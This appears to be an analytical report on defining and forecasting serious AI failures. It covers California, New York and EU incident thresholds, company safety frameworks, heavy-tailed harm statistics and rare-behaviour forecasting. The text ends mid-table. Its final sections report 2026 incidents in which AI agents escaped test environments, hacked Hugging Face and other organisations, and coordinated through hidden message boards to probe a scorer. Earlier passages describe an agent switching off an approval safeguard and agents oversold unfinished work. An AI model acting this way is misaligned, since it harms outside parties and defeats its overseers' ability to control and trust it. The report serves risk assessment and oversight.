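A rating that adds points for each dimension would count some harm twice, because slow detection and the lack of anyone to step in have already made the outcome worse. These two dimensions are more useful for judging a near miss or estimating what the same failure would do next time.

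### What turns an error into serious harm

A model can do serious harm on its own only if it can complete every step of a harmful course of action. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time but at the last only 1% of the time. It completes 0.7% of its attacks. A successor that succeeds at the last step half the time, and is no better at the others, completes 36%, about 50 times as many, although its average success rate across the four steps rises only from 68% to 80%.

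The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways that developers look for such changes. In a bottleneck assessment, they ask experts which missing skill now prevents severe harm, then test whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, people safely act out a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and developers compare how many in each group succeed. The simulation is more expensive, but it doesn't depend on the experts picking the right bottleneck.

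Access to real systems is the condition that the customer controls most directly. The ambulance company's agent needed access only to a test server, but it had passwords for 30 live systems. Without those passwords, the same disobedience would have produced an error message. A capability forecast alone can't predict the number of serious failures, because that number also depends on decisions about access that customers haven't made yet.

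An agent's speed matters relative to how fast people can correct its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments an hour, and a fault makes each one $50 too large. If staff need 30 minutes to notice the fault and another ten to stop it, the company overpays by about $67,000. An agent ten times as fast would overpay by about $667,000 in the same 40 minutes. To keep the loss at $67,000, staff would have to notice and stop the fault within four minutes, which would probably require another program to do the job.

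Many copies of one model can also fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which fails on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in 13 million. If they instead share a flaw that the same event triggers in all of them, all 100 fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but staff who can easily repair one agent a day may not cope with 100 at once. Human employees make similar mistakes too, but rarely identical ones, and someone usually does the job differently and notices the problem.

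### What counts under American law

California has the most important American law on the subject. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

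- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out honest mistakes. If an agent under proper supervision mistakenly deleted $2 billion worth of a bank's records, the loss would be twice the limit but would not count, because the agent had not committed a crime or evaded anyone. The reference to crimes is also hard to apply, because murder and theft normally require intent, and it is unclear how a court would decide whether a model's conduct met that test.

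Meeting either threshold is enough. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no damage qualifies, while one with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage falls below both thresholds. Damage excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that people could have found in much the same form elsewhere. It is unclear whether $2 million of damage at each of 1,000 companies, caused by copies of one model, would count as a "single incident".

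Developers don't have to report catastrophic risks as they arise. They have to report critical safety incidents, of which SB 53 has four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results;
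- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers cases in which nobody is harmed, and it doesn't apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it. For a loss of control, any bodily injury is enough, so the same law can require a report about one broken wrist but not about the bank's $2 billion. The whistleblower section has a slightly wider definition, which also includes a theft of weights that damages only property, according to AGORA's copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

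A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. An outsider who forecasts the number of incidents may therefore have to wait a year to check the forecast, and may not learn which company was involved.

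SB 53 may also miss many of the most capable models. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan has written that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, Anthropic has no duty to report incidents involving those models, though the law encourages it to. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to this definition by 1 January 2027.

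New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same exclusions and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The main difference is the 72-hour reporting deadline, which runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay a report by putting off the conclusion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections.

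The threshold of 50 deaths has no special scientific basis. California State Assembly staff described an earlier draft of SB 53 as covering risks of more than 100 deaths and later gave the figure as 50. New York also lowered its threshold from 100 to 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the two laws before New York's amendment and gives New York's threshold as 100 deaths. The $1 billion figure stayed the same in both states.

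### What counts in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold, with no minimum number of victims. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition applies regardless of cause, whether the system made a mistake or disobeyed instructions.

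Under Article 73, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems are those with uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or medical devices. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives examples of incidents and malfunctions from the draft guidance, including misclassifications, downtime and significant drops in accuracy. These count as serious incidents only if they lead to one of the harms listed in the Act.

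A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets the reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for the other harms.

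One weakness of the European definition is that the Act gives no figure for "serious" harm to property, so two companies could treat the same $5 million loss differently. The word "irreversible" also excludes some very harmful disruptions. If a city lost power for three days and then got it back, a company could argue that the disruption was reversible, even if people had died. The deaths would still make the incident serious, but the reporting deadline would be ten days instead of two.

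### What the companies count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if we read these amounts as only 2,000 people and $200 billion, the thresholds are 40 and 200 times as high as California's. OpenAI says it set them high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety work also covers lesser harms.

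OpenAI uses a lower bar for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in California and the EU, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage. The 50 refers only to deaths in this framework, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI also has an internal incident response plan, with definitions that are broader than the legal ones and designed for quick decisions. Staff rate an incident's severity under this plan, then check whether the law requires a report.

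The two thresholds serve different purposes. California's determines when a developer must send a report, which takes little effort, so a low threshold makes sense. OpenAI uses its threshold to decide which abilities to watch most closely and when to hold back a model. A company that halted development over every ability that might contribute to 51 injuries would probably halt often. But with such a high threshold, OpenAI could follow its main safety policy perfectly and still release a model that causes hundreds of deaths.

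The definition may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to rewrite the framework, partly because one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing version on 1 September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing "catastrophic risks". Its first version, from September 2023, gave examples of such harm: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives no figure. It refers to added expected harm "at severe scale", so both the probability and the size of the harm matter, but the company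 decides what counts as severe.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, observes that such company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators evidently adopted the frameworks' approach but not their numbers.

### One failure under each definition

The table rates the ambulance failure and a near miss in which a night supervisor notices the agent's action after two minutes and restores the old version before any call is misdirected. The table assumes the model is large enough for every law to apply.

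| Definition | Two deaths, nine injuries, $40 million | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk that came true | No | No |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Probably, as a loss of control; 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably, for the same reason; 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes; 10 days | No |
| OpenAI: severe harm | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2023 examples | No | No |
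| Google DeepMind: severe scale | Probably not, but no figure | No |

Under the American laws, the answer depends on whether switching off the approval program counts as a loss of control, which neither law defines. An agent that defeats its user's main safeguard seems to fit, but a developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the agent at any time.

Suppose instead that the agent had waited, the engineer had approved the update without spotting the fault, and the same two patients had died. The failure would still be a serious incident in Europe, where the classification of failures this size depends on the outcome. It would no longer be a critical safety incident in California or New York, where the classification depends on the cause, because the agent did as it was told. Under SB 53, only the model's developer has to report an incident, and it may not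 hear about a customer's accident for weeks.

None of the definitions covers the near miss, even though the agent behaved exactly the same way and the supervisor may have been looking at the right screen by chance. The Code of Practice mentions near misses only as background for a report about an actual incident.

### Scales with more than one step

The OECD has tried to fill this gap. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly do so. It defines a serious incident roughly as the EU's law does. An AI disaster is a step above that, disrupting a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using only its own resources. Under these definitions, the ambulance failure is a serious incident and the near miss is a hazard. The European Commission says it wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work.

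*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of Georgetown University, similarly separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. It also separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy. The classification makes it easier to compare incidents, but like the OECD's it doesn't measure how close a near miss came to disaster.

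The nuclear industry has used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) since 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated level 0. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and defence in depth, meaning how many layers of protection failed and how many were left. An event that harmed nobody can reach level 3 on defence in depth alone. A 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant was rated level 3 because it disabled several safety systems, although it released no radiation.

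INES rates radiation events, so it doesn't apply directly to software. As a loose comparison, a single death from radiation puts an event at level 4, so the ambulance failure would rate about the same. The near miss could be anywhere up to level 3, depending on what other safeguards protected the patients. It belongs near the top of that range if the only safeguard left was a supervisor who happened to be looking, and much lower if an automatic check would have withdrawn the update a minute later.

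### A fixed line or graded judgment

A fixed numerical threshold is harder for a company to argue its way around, because a regulator can check whether, for example, more than 50 people were seriously hurt. Forecasters also need a fixed threshold to give probabilities that others can score later. "A serious AI failure by the end of 2027" could mean as little as one death under the European definition or as many as thousands under OpenAI's, and a sensible forecaster would give very different probabilities for each.

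A fixed harm threshold can be applied only after people have been hurt, and a high one leaves very few cases to learn from. It also treats all failures on the same side of it alike. Under SB 53's $1 billion threshold, a $10 million loss that staff repaired within hours and a $900 million loss that nobody can recover both fall into the same category.

Graded judgment uses more of the available information, and it is the only practical way to deal with near misses. Near misses can be valuable, as aviation shows. Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have sent confidential reports of close calls to a system run by NASA, and investigators have used these reports to find hazards before they caused a crash. People report their own mistakes partly because the regulator usually waives penalties for those who do.

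A severity grade depends on the judgment of whoever assigns it. Japan's authorities had a detailed manual and decades of experience, yet they rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then 5, then 7 within about a month, as they learned more and assessed the reactors together. An AI company rating its own failures has no such manual or experience, and it has a strong interest in a low grade. It could also use the scale's complexity to defend a low grade, by explaining at length why one more remaining safeguard makes an event a 2 and not a 3.

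A fixed trigger for reporting and a graded scale for what happens afterwards would probably work better. The trigger should be an event that a company can confirm within hours, such as a model switching off a safeguard, using access nobody had given it or contributing to an injury. People outside the company would then assign the grade. The ambulance company's near miss would meet this trigger, while an honest mistake that a person caught in time would not.

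A regulator might receive more reports than it could review. If it received 1,000 a year, spent half an hour on each and investigated 50 of them for 40 hours apiece, the work would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. Agents are now so common, however, that the number of reports could be hundreds of times larger. The regulator would then have to sample them, but it would also have learned that agents routinely switch off their safeguards, which no existing definition requires anyone to report.

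## Estimating total harm when severe failures are rare

A criterion for consequential failures applies to one failure at a time, but developers and regulators also need to know the total harm a model's failures will do.

### The three factors

The basic estimate is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose people use a model for one million coding sessions a year. It fails in one session out of 1,000, and each failure costs $10 to fix, so the yearly loss is $10,000. Its successor fails in only one session out of 5,000. Because it is better, people use it for ten million sessions a year and give it more important work, so its average failure costs $200. It fails 2,000 times a year, and the yearly loss is $400,000.

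Total harm rose fortyfold even though the failure rate fell fivefold. To keep the loss at $10,000, the failure rate would have had to fall 200-fold, to one session in 200,000. Heavier use explains only part of the increase, because the expected loss per session also rose from 1 cent to 4 cents. The successor may still be worth using, because ten million sessions of more important work also produce more value.

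All three factors are hard to forecast. The number of uses can grow very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, use would grow eightfold in three months, and the failure rate would have to fall to an eighth of its old level to keep total harm constant. Use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which is hard to believe. The estimate also covers only one company and measures the value of the computing work, which rises with the length of sessions as well as their number.

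The failure rate depends on whose sessions researchers count. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce examined about 8,600 real transcripts from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. It looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, and for overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own, while severe overselling occurred in 1.8% and 0.1%. A million sessions would therefore include about 18,000 cases of severe overselling at the SWE-chat rate and about 1,000 at Transluce's. A forecaster who doesn't know which group future users will resemble has to allow for both rates.

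Complaints can make the average harm look higher than it is, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated the severity of reported failures by coding agents. It placed 65.1% of the failures on bug-fixing tasks and 68.4% of those on setup and configuration tasks in the top two levels of its severity scale. In one report, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that didn't work.

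Suppose 99% of failures cost $10 and 1% cost $1,000, and users report 1% of the cheap ones and half of the expensive ones. Out of 10,000 failures, users report 99 cheap ones and 50 expensive ones. The average cost in the reports is $342, but the true average is about $20. Multiplying the reported average by a failure rate measured across all sessions would overstate the total harm 17-fold. Reports are still useful for learning what kinds of severe failure occur.

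### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

Models have become much more accurate, but users also need to know when they will fail and how badly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. They ran each task five times, and also tested the models with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

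Their overall reliability score averages three qualities. Robustness is how well performance holds up under those changes, and predictability is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency is whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, take similar steps and use similar resources. The consistency of outcomes is scored for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four of the five succeed. The measure is meant to be independent of ability, so an agent that fails every run can still be consistent.

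Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it distinguished successes from failures no better than before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The overall score leaves out harm, so these results don't show that harmful failures are as common as ever. On τ-bench, rule violations such as charging or refunding the wrong amount were much less common among recent models, and most were of low or moderate severity. This suggests that such failures are getting rarer but not much easier to predict. Someone who can't predict which jobs an agent will get wrong can't give just those jobs to a person, and so has to check everything or accept the losses.

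Rabanser and colleagues measure harm with a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The overall average excludes this score because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe, but the severity scale can hide one too. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 20% of its tasks and another commits a high-severity violation in 5%. Both score 0.95. If a low-severity violation costs $10 and a high-severity one costs $10,000, the first agent loses $2,000 over 1,000 tasks and the second loses $500,000.

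The test is also too small to detect rare failures. An agent with no violations in all 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) could still have a violation rate of about 2%, and possibly a higher one, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. A language model judged the runs, which adds more errors.

### Heavy tails

People's heights have a light tail, as nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Financial losses often have a heavy tail, so one loss can exceed thousands of ordinary ones put together. The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

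P(cost > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible cost, and α sets how quickly large costs become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Suppose the cheapest failure costs $10 and α is 1.5. The average cost is then $30. One failure in 1,000 costs more than $1,000, and one in a million costs more than $100,000. With an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, and the same $30 average, one failure in 1,000 costs more than about $207, and one in a million costs more than about $414.

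The largest loss therefore grows with use. Under the Pareto distribution, the largest of n failures typically costs about m × n^(1/α). Going from 1,000 failures to a million raises the typical largest loss a hundredfold in this example, but only doubles it under the exponential distribution. A company that has never lost more than $1,000 to one failure has no reason to treat that as a limit.

Rare cases can also dominate the average. If α is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the average failure costs $110, and about 53% of that average comes from failures in the most expensive 0.1% of the distribution. A company with records of 1,000 failures has a 37% chance of having seen none of these. If so, it will on average calculate a cost of $51 per failure, less than half the true figure, and nothing in its records will look wrong. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. Real losses are finite,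 so the average then depends mostly on the largest possible loss, which is the hardest thing to estimate from ordinary data.

When harm is heavy-tailed, misbehaviour can also become much rarer without much reduction in harm. Suppose a model causes 990 failures costing $10 each and ten costing $10,000 each, for a total of $109,900. The developer trains away 90% of the $10 failures but none of the $10,000 ones. The number of failures falls by 89%, but the harm falls by only 8%. If use then doubles, the harm is 84% higher than at the start.

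### What coding agents' mistakes cost

In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) fear that this is already happening. They note that recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, show models misbehaving less often. But they argue that evaluations and training mostly target common failures that do little harm, so severe ones could continue or get worse. To see how concentrated the harm is, they estimated the damage from agents' mistakes in 25,400 of Apollo Research's own coding sessions.

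The most costly 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total cost, and the most costly 1% (254 sessions) accounted for 20%. On average, sessions in the top 1% therefore cost about 20 times the overall mean, while those in the bottom 90% cost about half of it.

The table compares these shares with an exponential distribution and with a pure Pareto whose α, about 1.32, is chosen to match the 57%.

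| | Share of cost from the top 10% | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's sessions | 57% | 20% |
| Exponential | 33% | 6% |
| Pure Pareto matched to the 57% | 57% | 32% |

In a pure Pareto distribution, the top 1%'s share of the total is the square of the top 10%'s share, which here would be 0.57², or about 32%. The actual share is 20%, well below that but far above the 6% expected from an exponential distribution. The costs are therefore much more concentrated than in a typical light-tailed distribution, but the most expensive sessions cost less than a single Pareto curve through all the data would predict.

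One explanation is that the tail eventually gets thinner. A cutoff Pareto follows the ordinary Pareto up to a certain level and then falls off much faster. Scheurer and colleagues found that a cutoff or ordinary Pareto fit their data best, and an exponential fit much worse.

A Pareto distribution may describe only the expensive sessions, so the gap between 32% and 20% doesn't rule out a heavy tail. The costliest 1% of sessions accounts for 35% of the cost of the costliest 10% (20 / 57), which fits a Pareto with an α of about 1.8. That tail is lighter than the one in the table but still heavy. With 10,000 times more sessions, the largest loss would grow about 150-fold at an α of 1.8 and about 1,000-fold at 1.32.

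The choice of curve hardly matters for the sessions Apollo has already seen, but makes a large difference when there are many more. In 254 million sessions, 10,000 times as many, the most expensive would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the ordinary Pareto.

A forecaster who finds the cutoff Pareto more plausible still can't ignore the ordinary one. Weighting the cutoff Pareto at 80% and the ordinary Pareto at 20% gives an average of $160,000, and 95% of that comes from the ordinary Pareto. The ordinary Pareto would contribute more than half of the average at any weight above about 1.3%.

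It's reasonable to expect some cutoff, because an agent can't destroy more than it can reach and somebody usually notices a failing session before long. But both limits depend on how people use agents now. A cutoff estimated from sessions in which agents edit a research company's code doesn't apply to agents that control a bank's payments. Even if the cutoff Pareto is the right curve for Apollo's sessions, its $10,000 forecast for 254 million sessions holds only if those sessions are much like Apollo's.

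A research company's staff may also catch mistakes sooner than other users would. Transluce's sessions differed greatly from the public ones, so one company's agents may not be typical.

### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

Data on harm accumulate only after people have used a model. Before release, a developer has a few hundred or a few thousand test queries and wants to predict what the model will do across millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from each query.

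A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer may get a dangerous one if someone asks it again. The probability that a query produces a given bad behaviour is its elicitation probability. Two queries that both got safe answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in 1,000, and a test that records only pass or fail can't distinguish them. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and with more users, it is more likely that someone will send an even riskier query.

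The method predicts how risky the worst query will be. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Results from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggest that for the riskiest queries the logarithm of a score's rarity falls on a straight line. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ(n), then:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

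The constant a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

This means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst query's probability by a constant factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and the tenth riskiest, which represents the worst query in 100, has a probability of 10⁻⁸. The developer would probably never see the behaviour in the test. The exponent shrank from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, so it should be −4.5 for 10,000 queries and about −3.4 for 100,000. At 100,000 queries, the worst one should produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts.

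The result is sensitive to luck in the ten highest scores. If the riskiest test query had a probability of 10⁻⁵·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 400, six times as high.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one, just as an agent's small chance of a mistake on each action adds up over a long job. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A determined person can therefore get a harmful answer by asking often enough, even if no single query works reliably.

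For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, which implies that the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These large errors are less worrying because most of the probabilities were tiny, and the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion rarely matters.

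The method also erred mostly on the safer side, underestimating the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It worked on a different kind of behaviour too, in a test where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The model was given up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and the forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act.

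The main assumption is that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers violate it by adapting to whatever the model refuses, and ordinary users violate it when they find new uses for a better model. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but neither would contain the new uses. They also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of queries. They expect the line to extend that far but haven't shown it.

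Another obstacle is that estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by simple repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces this number by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then correcting for how much less likely the original model is to give the same answers. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce them, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, and it matches simple repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

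Both methods need queries to start from, so they may miss a failure that only a very unusual input would trigger. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the chance of such a failure without finding any input that causes it. Such estimates would be especially useful against a model that behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later.

These methods forecast only how likely a behaviour is, so a developer must still estimate how much harm it would cause. They also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance.

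### From repair bills to catastrophes

One objection to using Apollo's data to estimate catastrophic harm is that coding mistakes and catastrophes have different causes. A bad session costs money because someone has to redo the work. A catastrophe might come from an attack on a power grid or a model that escapes its developer's control, and we can learn little about how likely those are from the cost of repairing code. Even the ordinary Pareto's forecast of $760,000 is about 1,300 times smaller than the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Extending the curve that far would mean relying on it where there are no data.

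This is a good objection to calculating the probability of a catastrophe from repair bills. It is weaker against the claim that counting failures is a poor way to measure harm, because that claim doesn't depend on the exact curve. Scheurer and colleagues also point out that AI agents caused the most serious misalignment incidents so far in 2026, even though developers were reporting less frequent misbehaviour. This is consistent with severe failures not declining along with common ones, but growing use could produce the same pattern.

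People who study catastrophic risk disagree about whether it comes mainly from rare lapses. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) argues that existential risk from misaligned AI could exceed 10% even if models do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively replies that most of the risk probably comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, though rare lapses could make such AIs considerably more likely. If he is right, a forecaster needs evidence about models' goals, and better statistics on rare mistakes would help only indirectly.

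Ordinary losses and catastrophes therefore need separate estimates. A forecaster can estimate ordinary losses from records of use, testing several curves for the tail of the distribution. For catastrophes, the forecaster has to describe specific ways they could happen and estimate the probability and severity of each, using expert judgment where there are no data.

Leaving out catastrophes because none has been observed can make the estimate of total harm far too low. Suppose the successor model in the first example also has a one-in-a-billion chance per session of causing a $1 billion loss. That adds an expected loss of $1 per session, or $10 million over the year's ten million sessions. This is 25 times the $400,000 from ordinary failures. There is a 99% chance that no such loss occurs that year, and the company would then record only the $400,000. Ruling out a risk that small by observation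 alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion sessions without a catastrophe.

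## What the incidents of 2026 show about the threshold

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. The worst of these attacks injured nobody and did little economic damage, so it falls far short of the legal definitions of a catastrophe. But forecasters can now use real cases to check which conditions turn a model's misbehaviour into harm to outsiders.

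### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work on its own task without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which Modal's technology chief confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

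Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had set up a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

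Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a detection system using language models flagged it, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events for the company. Hugging Face went public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. This fits a Reuters report, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in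 wake of OpenAI attack*, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its account.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. About six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it and resumed the tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

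### The cases that came out later

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face*, 2026). This soon proved wrong. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Outside researchers also found further traces, including more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated work on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa (Fortune, 2026).

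Some of the agents were doing ordinary research, not hacking tests. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on four attempts to get into government and university data systems in May and June. Three apparently failed. The other reached aggregate Australian health-spending data and some non-public files, though the authorities had found no evidence that it exposed patients' records.

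Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI also found 53 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties. The activity included what the company calls agent spam, or posts on other people's sites that may alter information there and need cleaning up (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026)).

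In September OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing model misbehaviour, starting with six reports. By mid-October the company had disclosed 19 incidents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of them, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

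Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms*, 2026). Google's Gemini entered real companies' systems in May during an evaluation run by the Israeli company Irregular.

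| Developer | When (2026) | What the agents reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
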